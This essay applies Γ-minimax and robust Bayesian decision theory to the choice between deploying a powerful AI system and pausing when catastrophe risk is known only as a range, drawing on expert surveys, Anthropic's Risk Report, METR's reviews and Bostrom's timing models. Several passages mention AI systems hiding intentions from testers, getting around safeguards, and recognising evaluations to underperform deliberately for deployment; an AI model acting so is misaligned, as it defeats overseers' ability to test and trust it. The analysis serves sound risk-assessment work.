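# Minimax decisions on deploying or pausing AI when the probability of catastrophe is known only within a range

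## Choosing between deployment and a pause when the risk is known only as a range

A developer that has built a powerful AI system, or a regulator with authority over its release, has to choose between deploying the system and pausing. Deployment brings benefits if all goes well, but it might end in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible, civilisation-scale loss such as human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Nobody has a record of such events from which to compute a frequency, so the evidence may support only a range of probabilities, say 0.2 to 5 percent, with no good reason to prefer one figure in that range to another.

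Robust Bayesian decision theory, developed in statistics and economics, covers how to choose when a probability is known only within a range. It replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian theory with a set of distributions, usually written Γ (capital gamma). Under its best-known rule, Γ-minimax, the decision maker takes the action whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, call minimax choice over a set of distributions perhaps the best-studied criterion in the literature.

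### States, actions and losses

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, set up a decision problem as a simple game. A decision maker picks an action, then Nature, which stands for everything the decision maker does not control, reveals the state of the world. The decision maker's loss depends on the action and the state, and a negative loss is a gain. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses across the states, weighted by the probability of each state.

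Grünwald and Dawid also assume that Nature's choice of state does not depend on the action. For AI deployment, the states must therefore be facts about the system that hold whether or not anyone deploys it: deploying it would end in catastrophe, or deploying it would be safe. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" cannot be the states, because whether a catastrophe happens depends on whether anyone deploys the system. The probability of the first state, p, is the probability of catastrophe given deployment, which people loosely call the probability of catastrophe.

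Let B be the benefit of a safe deployment and L the loss in a catastrophe, and count pausing as zero. The losses are then:

| Action | Deployment would be safe | Deployment would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −B | L |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are partly an arbitrary choice of origin for the scale. But giving a pause the same value in both columns also assumes that nothing that happens during the pause depends on whether the system is dangerous. That would be false if a rival were about to release a copy of the same system.

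### The break-even probability

Deploying has an expected loss of pL − (1 − p)B, and pausing has an expected loss of zero. The two are equal when pL = (1 − p)B. Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even probability:

p* = B / (B + L)

Deployment has the lower expected loss when the probability of catastrophe is below p*, and a pause does when it is above. This threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the unit used to measure them doesn't affect it.

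If B = 10 and L = 990, a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a safe deployment is good, and p* is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. The expected loss from deploying is 1,000p − 10. These figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates.

Statisticians have long used cut-offs of this kind. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing what share of the units is defective. There is generally a share below which accepting is better and above which rejecting is better. The inspector could in principle find the actual share by checking every unit, and takes a sample only because a full check costs too much. No comparable check, at any cost, can establish the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

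The formula also assumes that B and L can be measured on the same scale. Wald noticed that this can be awkward when one kind of error may kill people and another may only lose money. He suggested that it may then be better to limit the probability of the graver error, and the general theory still applies under that restriction. Someone who thinks that human extinction and forgone economic growth cannot be measured on the same scale might well prefer such a limit to the formula.

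### One best guess, or a range

The choice in this example is easy for someone with a single best guess of the probability. They deploy if the guess is half a percent and pause if it is 2 percent.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss of deploying | Expected loss of pausing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −8 | 0 | Deploy |
| 0.5% | −5 | 0 | Deploy |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 2% | 10 | 0 | Pause |
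| 5% | 40 | 0 | Pause |

If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.2 to 5 percent, the range includes p*, and the recommended choice depends on the row of the table.

Using the middle of the range does not settle the choice, because two reasonable-looking ways of finding the middle give different answers. The ordinary midpoint is 2.6 percent, at which deploying has an expected loss of 16 and a pause is clearly better. People who deal with small probabilities often compare them by ratio instead, which puts the middle at 1 percent (five times 0.2 and a fifth of 5), exactly the break-even value between deploying and pausing. The evidence that produced the range does not favour either method.

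Economists would call this problem ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The decision maker is unsure of the probability distribution itself, whereas under risk they know the distribution and are unsure only of the outcome.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) retells the standard illustration, a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are either red or black. The subject is told that urn A has 50 of each colour but isn't told the mix in urn B. The subject bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if the guess is right. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer urn A to urn B.

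No single probability for urn B fits that pattern. If black from A is a better bet than black from B, then black from B must have a probability below one half. By the same reasoning, so must red from B, but the two probabilities have to add up to one.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject knows too little about urn B to form a single prior (a probability distribution held before seeing new data). The subject instead considers a set of priors and values each bet at its lowest expected value across the set. Suppose the set covers every mix of urn B from 40 to 60 black balls. The lowest expected value of a bet on black is then $40, which occurs with 40 black balls. A bet on red has the same minimum, which occurs with 60 black balls. Either bet on urn A is worth $50.

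The decision maker needs a further rule only when p* falls inside the range of probabilities. Otherwise, every probability in the range favours the same option. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it does at least as well when each option is valued at its minimum expected payoff across the set. In the deployment example, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 percent would make deployment objectively rational, and a range from 2 to 5 percent would do the same for a pause. Higher stakes can also settle the choice, since if L were 9,900, p* would fall to about 0.1 percent, below the whole of the original range, and every probability in it would favour a pause.

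### The Γ-minimax rule

Γ-minimax is one such rule. It starts from the admissible set, or credal set: all the probability distributions that the evidence does not exclude. (Statisticians also use "admissible" for a decision rule that no other rule beats across the board. Wald's book has the word in both senses.) For each action, the decision maker finds the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set gives. The choice then goes to the action for which this highest figure is lowest. In symbols, with E_P for the expectation under a distribution P:

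choose the action a that minimises max over P in Γ of E_P[loss(a)]

Economists usually work with utilities, which are losses with the sign reversed, and know the same rule as maxmin expected utility.

The example has only two states, so a single number p determines the distribution, and the admissible set is the interval from 0.2 to 5 percent. The expected loss from deploying is highest at 5 percent, where it is 40. Pausing has an expected loss of 0 throughout the interval, so the minimax choice is to pause. Pausing forgoes the most if the true probability is 0.2 percent, where deploying has an expected gain of 8.

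Expected loss is linear in the distribution, as Grünwald and Dawid prove in general, so over an interval it is highest at one of the ends. The expected loss of deploying rises with p, so the worst case is always the upper end. With the expected loss of pausing fixed at zero, the rule is to deploy if the upper end of the range is below p* and pause if it is above.

The rule is simple to use but rather blunt, because the lower end of the range doesn't affect the decision. A developer whose evidence allows 0.2 to 5 percent gets the same answer as one whose evidence allows 4.9 to 5 percent, though the first has far more reason for optimism. A safety argument that lowers the bottom of the range to one in a million but leaves the top where it was doesn't change the decision. The decision would reverse only if new evidence pushed the upper end below 1 percent or the stakes changed. With L still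 at 990, the benefit of a safe deployment would have to rise from 10 to more than 52 for p* to exceed 5 percent.

Someone who pauses on these grounds need not believe that the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent. The distinction has no practical effect in this example, because a Bayesian who did believe it would also pause. It matters when each action has a different worst-case distribution. In the bets on urn B, for example, the low values of black and red come from incompatible assumptions about the same urn. The developer would face the same situation if pausing had its own dangers.

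### Between Bayes and Wald

How cautious the rule is depends on the size of the set of distributions. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) and *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) both give the two limiting cases. If the set has a single member, Γ-minimax is ordinary Bayesian choice. If it contains every possible distribution, Γ-minimax is the minimax rule that Wald studied, which judges an action by its loss in the worst state. This is because the set then includes distributions that treat a single state as certain, and no average loss over states can exceed the loss in the worst one.

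For AI deployment, that second limit is severe. The full set includes a catastrophe probability of 100 percent, at which deploying loses 990 regardless of B, the value of a safe deployment. B could be 10 or 10 million and the rule would still favor pausing, so long as a catastrophe is worse than nothing and not strictly impossible. Evidence about how likely the catastrophe is has no effect either. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) harshly criticizes Wald's rule for this reason, describing someone who follows it as irrational and extremely pessimistic in every situation.

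Γ-minimax addresses part of that complaint. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, place it between the Bayesian approach, which seeks good average performance, and the minimax approach, which guards against the least favourable outcome however unlikely it is. In the running example, the evidence rules out everything above 5 percent, which lowers the worst expected loss from 990 to 40 and puts B back into the formula. Within the set, though, Γ-minimax is as pessimistic as Wald's rule. Grünwald and Dawid, who say they are neutral on the method, caution that it has problems of its own, as all minimax approaches do. The answer also depends heavily on the upper end of the range, so it can be no better than the reasoning that put that end at 5 percent rather than 0.9 percent.

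### Origin of the rule

Wald assumed that a statistician knows only that the true distribution belongs to some given class. In many problems, Wald thought, one cannot assume that a prior over that class exists, and where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. A minimax solution then seemed reasonable. This did not cover the common case in which the experimenter knows something about the prior, but not enough to write it down. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic credit the statistician Herbert Robbins with proposing the Γ-minimax approach for such cases in 1951, and name a 1952 paper by I. J. Good as the other founding work. Leonid Hurwicz had a related idea in 1951. According to *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022), Hurwicz proposed using several priors for some of the unknown quantities and one prior for the rest, and called this a generalised Bayes-minimax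 principle. It would suit a developer who has a fair idea of the benefits of deployment but only a vague one of the dangers. Statisticians worked out Γ-minimax theory for particular families of distributions in the 1970s, and over the next two decades it became a branch of research on Bayesian robustness, in which a group at Purdue University played a leading part.

Economists derived the same rule from people's preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who mention Cedric Smith's 1961 proposal to work with an interval of priors, asked what conditions a person's preferences among uncertain prospects must meet if the person ranks those prospects by their minimum expected utility over a set of priors. Their theorem, published in its final form in 1989, gives the exact conditions. They noted that it also helps explain Wald's criterion, if one reads the set as the distributions possible in a statistical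 problem rather than as somebody's beliefs.

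## How evidence yields a range of catastrophe probabilities

Under Γ-minimax, the upper end of the range determines whether to deploy, so whoever builds the range largely makes the decision. Analysts build ranges from expert opinion, multi-step arguments, a margin around a baseline estimate, or written scenarios to which someone then assigns probabilities. These methods rest on different assumptions, so the same evidence can put the upper end above or below the 1 percent break-even probability, depending on the method.

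### Surveys and forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to estimate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panellists answered separately for two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

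Other exercises asked different people about different events. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. A team that included researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. In this method, participants see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the findings, and the University of Queensland (2026) states what counted as catastrophic. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

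| Source | Event | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | Median expert, slow progress: 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100. Rapid progress: 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | Advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction | 38–51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording |
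| University of Queensland | Within five years, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights | More than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody acts, and for 5 of them with pragmatic mitigation |
| Hadshar | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |

Only the survey by Grace and colleagues asked about an outcome as grave as the catastrophe in the deployment example. LEAP and the tournament defined catastrophe by the number of deaths, so their definitions include a disaster from which civilisation recovers but exclude a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The Delphi threshold is far lower, since a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

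The questions were also about AI as a whole up to some date, whereas a developer needs the probability that one particular deployment ends in catastrophe. The median LEAP expert gives 5 percent by 2050 under rapid progress, which is about 0.2 percent a year for all AI systems together if spread evenly. To get a figure for its next model, the developer would have to decide how much of that 0.2 percent to assign to it, and the survey provides no basis for that choice.

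Small differences in wording can also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after readers noticed that it had presented the answers to one question as the panellists' own probabilities, when the question had asked them to predict how other people would judge the outcome.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament is hard to attribute to ignorance of each other's arguments. Participants deliberated in four stages between June and October 2022, and the experts' estimate was still more than five times the superforecasters' at the end.

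### Pooling the estimates or keeping the range

Suppose three experts estimate the monthly probability of catastrophe from a deployed system at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent, and a regulator lets the system run only if that probability is at most 1 percent.

| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Within the 1% cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.7% | Yes |
| Average | 1.6% | No |
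| Maximum | 4% | No |

If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is the average of their estimates, 1.6 percent. But the third expert's estimate accounts for about 85 percent of that figure, so the result depends on how much weight this expert deserves. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, the average is above the cap whenever the third expert's weight is more than about 18 percent. The median has the opposite defect of being too insensitive to the third expert's estimate, and would stay at 0.5 percent if that estimate were 40 percent instead of 4.

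Keeping the whole range avoids having to weight the experts' estimates. The admissible set then runs from 0.2 to 4 percent, and Γ-minimax uses the 4 percent, so the most worried expert can in effect block deployment alone.

That may be tolerable with three carefully chosen experts. It can't work with thousands of survey respondents, because somebody will always answer close to 100 percent, and each extra respondent can only widen the range. The analyst then has to trim the extremes, which takes another judgement about how much to trim. Even severe trimming would not bring the top of the range in the survey by Grace and colleagues near 1 percent. At least 38 percent of the respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more, so the middle half of the answers would still reach at least 10 percent.

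A range of opinions can also be too narrow. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, listed six members' probabilities for a major natural pandemic over ten years. They ranged from 10 to 30 percent, with a geometric mean of 22 percent, which the group used as its pooled estimate. The group also cited a historical rate of four such pandemics in the past century, which implies a 33.5 percent chance per decade. The forecasters may have had good reasons to go lower, but an admissible set made only of their six answers would exclude the probability implied by the historical record.

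### Arguments in steps

A developer can also reason from the system itself, by splitting the route to catastrophe into conditions that must all hold. Suppose there are three:

- The system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe: 0.5 to 0.9.
- If it is capable enough, it would try to: 0.1 to 0.5.
- If it is capable enough and tries, the safeguards fail to stop it: 0.05 to 0.4.

Multiplying the three lower figures gives 0.25 percent, and multiplying the three upper figures gives 18 percent. The upper result is 72 times the lower one, although no input's upper figure is more than eight times its lower figure.

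Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. The second must be the probability that a dangerously capable system would try to cause a catastrophe, and tests on weaker systems may be poor evidence of that. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. If people could use the same system to build a biological weapon, that risk adds to the total probability.

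The upper figure of 18 percent assumes that all three inputs can be at their highest together. Evidence sometimes rules out this combination, which makes the admissible set smaller than the three ranges alone would allow. With AI, however, the combination is plausible, because a more capable system scores higher on the first condition and is probably also better at hiding its intentions from testers and getting around safeguards.

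Breaking the argument into parts shows where evidence would help most. To bring the upper end of the range below 1 percent through better safeguards alone, the developer would have to show that the safeguards fail at most 2.2 percent of the time against a capable system trying to defeat them, compared with the current upper figure of 40 percent.

### What assessments of current models can exclude

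In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI developer Anthropic gives a step-by-step argument, with eight main claims, that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the claims express likelihood in words. For example, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

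Words like these can stand for a wide range of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 5 percent, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that mitigation fails 30 to 45 percent of the time. These readings are not Anthropic's. Multiplying them gives 0.3 to about 2.3 percent for this route, before allowing for the chance that a misaligned model never attempts anything catastrophic. The break-even probability of 1 percent falls inside that range.

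Anthropic bases its judgment that the misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. On any one of these alone, it calls the misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four lines make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if a single fault could undermine several of them.

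One possible fault is that models notice when someone is testing them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence about both earlier and current models.

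METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

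In the three-step example, their reasoning limits the first factor to a narrow range and leaves the other two wide. If limited capabilities keep the first factor at or below 0.02, the upper end is at most 0.4 percent, even with 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two. The upper end passes 1 percent once the first factor exceeds 0.05. This kind of assurance stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November and drew on extensive non-public data, also judged that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development.

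The October review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Based on examples missing from the public version, it judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who rely on the public version may therefore exclude distributions that a better-informed reader would keep.

### Neighbourhoods of a baseline

Doubt about the method itself, of the sort that Jurkovic and colleagues express, is difficult to assign to any one step of an argument. Robust statistics has a simple way to represent it. The analyst starts with a baseline distribution P₀ and allows a probability ε (epsilon) that the analysis behind it is wrong. The admissible set then contains every distribution of the form

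P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. Statisticians call this ε-contamination.

With a baseline catastrophe probability of 0.5 percent and an ε of 2 percent, the range runs from 0.49 percent to about 2.5 percent. The lower end, 0.98 × 0.5, applies if catastrophe is impossible under Q. The upper end, 0.98 × 0.5 + 2, applies if catastrophe is certain under Q. The range extends much further above the baseline than below it because the baseline is already close to zero. Of the upper figure, 2 percentage points come from ε and about half a point comes from the baseline.

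Letting Q be any distribution is a strong assumption, since a flawed analysis does not usually mean that catastrophe is certain. If the analyst can defend a limit of 20 percent on the probability of catastrophe when the analysis is wrong, the upper end of the range falls to 0.89 percent, and the Γ-minimax choice changes from pausing to deploying.

A Kullback–Leibler ball takes in distributions according to their distance from the baseline. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from P₀ is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P and P₀ assign. Roughly speaking, it measures how quickly data generated by P would show that P₀ is wrong. With only two states, the ball of radius η (eta) contains every catastrophe probability p for which

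p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ η

A radius of 0.02 happens to give the same upper end as the contamination example. The two methods part ways when the baseline changes:

| Baseline | ε-contamination, ε = 0.02 | Kullback–Leibler ball, η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.49% to 2.5% | 0% to 2.5% |
| 0.005% | 0.005% to 2.0% | 0% to 0.5% |

Safety work that cuts the baseline a hundredfold barely lowers the upper end of the range under contamination, and the minimax choice is still to pause. In the Kullback–Leibler ball, the same work brings the upper end well below 1 percent, and the developer can deploy. Contamination suits an analyst who thinks the whole analysis might be worthless, and so wouldn't be reassured by a better result from it, while the ball suits one who thinks the analysis is roughly right but imprecise.

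Evidence rarely determines ε or η. At least ε has a plain meaning, and an organisation could in principle estimate it by checking how often its past safety analyses turned out to be badly wrong. It would need a long record, and the past errors would have to resemble the ones it worries about now.

If the baseline gives an event zero probability, so does every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around it, however large the radius. A danger left out of the baseline because nobody thought of it therefore has zero probability throughout the ball.

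### Scenarios and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about unforeseen dangers. It argues that frontier AI poses a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, because the list of possible events is itself incomplete. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what liver damage looks like and needs to learn only how often it occurs. Nobody has such a list of AI catastrophes, and people tend to fill the gap with disasters that have already happened, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

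Under one proposal, a team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision makers receive a summary of the results, and the process repeats. Over time, the accounts come to include events that no one had imagined before.

The model for this is terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. A 2024 exercise described a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta and specified the weight of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Insurers then had to estimate property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims.

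The simplest model is the compound Poisson process that insurers use. Catastrophic events occur randomly at a constant average rate λ, and each causes a loss drawn from some distribution. The total loss by time t is the sum of the losses from all events up to then. The probability of at least one event by time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose the underwriters disagree about three scenarios, with estimates ranging from 1 to 10 occurrences per 10,000 years for the first, 1 to 20 for the second and 2 to 30 for the third. If the scenarios are independent, the rates add up to between 4 and 60 per 10,000 years, and the probability of at least one catastrophe in a decade is between 0.4 and 5.8 percent. The formula assumes that catastrophes can recur, which is false for extinction, but this hardly affects the result at rates this low.

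Carpenter and colleagues aim to produce probability distributions over outcomes, not an admissible set. A set would result if several underwriters priced the same scenarios and nobody averaged their answers. Its upper end, 5.8 percent, covers only the three listed scenarios. Adding a fourth would raise the total, so the probability of catastrophe could exceed 5.8 percent.

They also expect the exercise to temper pessimism, because an implausible story should receive a low probability once someone has written out all its causes. This may not happen, since psychologists have repeatedly found that added detail can make a story seem more likely, even though it can only lower the story's probability. Separating the writers from the underwriters may help, because the underwriters have no stake in the story.

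A reassuring exercise also rules out little. In a RAND study, teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have converged on a deadlier weapon or found other ways to use a model for mass harm.

### Who decides which distributions to admit

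At present the developer largely decides. Anthropic wrote its own risk report and set the thresholds in it. It also had the right to redact METR's October review or veto its publication, though it redacted nothing. Standards offer limited help so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyses likelihoods. But it also notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI, and that there is no stable scientific consensus to build on.

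Researchers who cite the same survey can choose very different probabilities of catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent and the mean was above 10, depending on the question. Jones sets the extinction risk over roughly the next decade at 1 percent, with a range from 0 to 2 percent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the same survey and an older one, and choose a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a country that races to build superintelligence. They call the figure evidence-based but give no calculation for it. Some of the gap is justified, because Jones counts only extinction, while Roussel and colleagues also count a permanent loss of human control.

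Jones calls the 0 to 2 percent range relatively conservative. It is conservative for that paper's purpose, because a low risk makes it harder to show that heavy spending on safety is worthwhile. The model's recommended spending is still 15.8 percent of GDP at a risk of 1 percent, and 8.3 percent at half a percent. For a developer deciding whether to deploy, the same range would not be conservative, since its upper end is below most of the survey figures. Jones also treats every value in the range as equally likely, which in the deployment example is equivalent to a single estimate of 1 percent and would put the developer exactly at the break-even point. Under Γ-minimax, the developer would use the 2 percent figure and pause.

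Under a minimax rule, the parties have an incentive to dispute these choices. A developer that wants to deploy gains by excluding the most pessimistic distribution, while an opponent of deployment needs to get only one such distribution admitted. The parties could reduce this incentive by agreeing on the admission test before anyone knows which side of the threshold the range will fall on.

The upper end of the range usually has the least evidence behind it. In an expert panel, dozens of answers may support the median while one or two people determine the maximum. A figure that is too high is also slow to correct through experience, because even if each of ten deployments carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of them caused one. The distributions at the top of the range include those in which a system behaves well because it recognises the tests,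 so more good results on similar tests would do little to exclude them.

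## How much catastrophe risk to accept

In the deployment example, the break-even probability of 1 percent came from two invented figures, a benefit of 10 and a loss of 990. People who have tried to estimate real figures get break-even probabilities from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent. The whole range of 0.2 to 5 percent favours pausing at the lowest of these break-even probabilities and deploying at the highest, so a rule such as Γ-minimax is needed only by people whose break-even probability falls within that range.

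Most of the spread in acceptable risk comes from value judgements, such as whether to count the lives of people not yet born, rather than from facts about AI.

### Counting years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the benefit and the loss in years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) went well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years in this case. If the launch went badly, everyone would die at once.

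With a probability x of the bad outcome, an immediate launch gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

This is the break-even formula with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The loss is only about 3 percent of the benefit, because people who would die within decades anyway have little to lose. In the deployment example, the loss from catastrophe was 99 times the benefit of a safe deployment.

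The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, the cut-off would be 67 percent. Even 33 percent is far above the 12 percent that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

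The 97 percent cut-off depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the cut-off drops to 44 percent.

### Waiting instead of never launching

The go/no-go model compares launching now with never launching. A pause is usually temporary, and Bostrom's second model allows for that. The initial risk p₀ falls by a constant fraction g each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. With r = −ln(1 − g), the launch time that gives the most expected years of life is

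t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Putting t* back into the model shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start. With the same death rates as before, and no discounting, the results are:

| Annual fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
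|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The option to wait affects the acceptable risk far more than any detail of the go/no-go model. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the option to wait lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 10 percent. Each person has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes during a year's delay, so delay is worthwhile only while it lowers the launch risk by about that much. Long waits make sense only when research progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast progress soon makes further delay unnecessary.

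Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test it directly. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power might accumulate and make later AI progress more abrupt.

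Most of these models assume that the decision maker knows the initial risk. In a version with safety tests, Bostrom instead considers seven possible values, from 1 to 99 percent, and treats them as equally likely. Their average is 50 percent, which is below the break-even probability of 97 percent, so someone choosing between launching now and never launching would launch. A Γ-minimax decision maker who would not put weights on the seven values would use the highest, 99 percent, and would never launch.

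### Future generations and consent

All these figures cover only people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom left the effects on future generations for later work. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says this work might never get done and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

Adding future people to the go/no-go model shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would continue at its present size for N years beyond the lives of people now alive. Each of those years adds one year of life per person living today, so the loss in a catastrophe rises from 40 to 40 + N. If superintelligence does nothing for future people, the break-even probability becomes 1,360/(1,400 + N). That is 12 percent for a future of 10,000 years and 0.14 percent for one of a million years.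 (If the lost future had unlimited value, it would be zero.)

But a successful launch could also benefit future people. If it made their lives twice as good, counting them would increase the benefit as well as the loss, and the break-even probability for a million-year future would be about 50 percent. Counting future generations therefore doesn't necessarily favour caution when the only alternative is never to launch.

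When people can wait, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by as little as one in two million, since a year is a tiny fraction of a million years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from this point of view if they made extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the far future, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped found the case for caring about it. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström regards this disclaimer as an easy way to disown the conclusion, and worries that policymakers will use the paper anyway.

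Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises, and guesses, without survey evidence, that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. If so, those people either care about something other than their own lifespan or value the extra 1,360 years at only about a hundredth of the 40 they already expect. Bostrom does value extra years less in a life that is already long, but only slightly less. In the go/no-go model, the curvature that Bostrom takes from health economics lowers the cut-off from 97 to 93 percent.

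Häggström also demands informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban. No calculation of average life expectancy can replace that consent, partly because people's interests differ. Suppose a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80 percent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only below 25 percent. At a risk of 33 percent, the break-even point for the average person, the younger person would lose on average and would be taking the risk mostly for other people's benefit.

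### Economic growth against extinction

Economists usually weigh extinction against higher consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published as Jones 2024) sets out two simple models that later work has built on. The first assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. For an average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the extra year is worth the risk.

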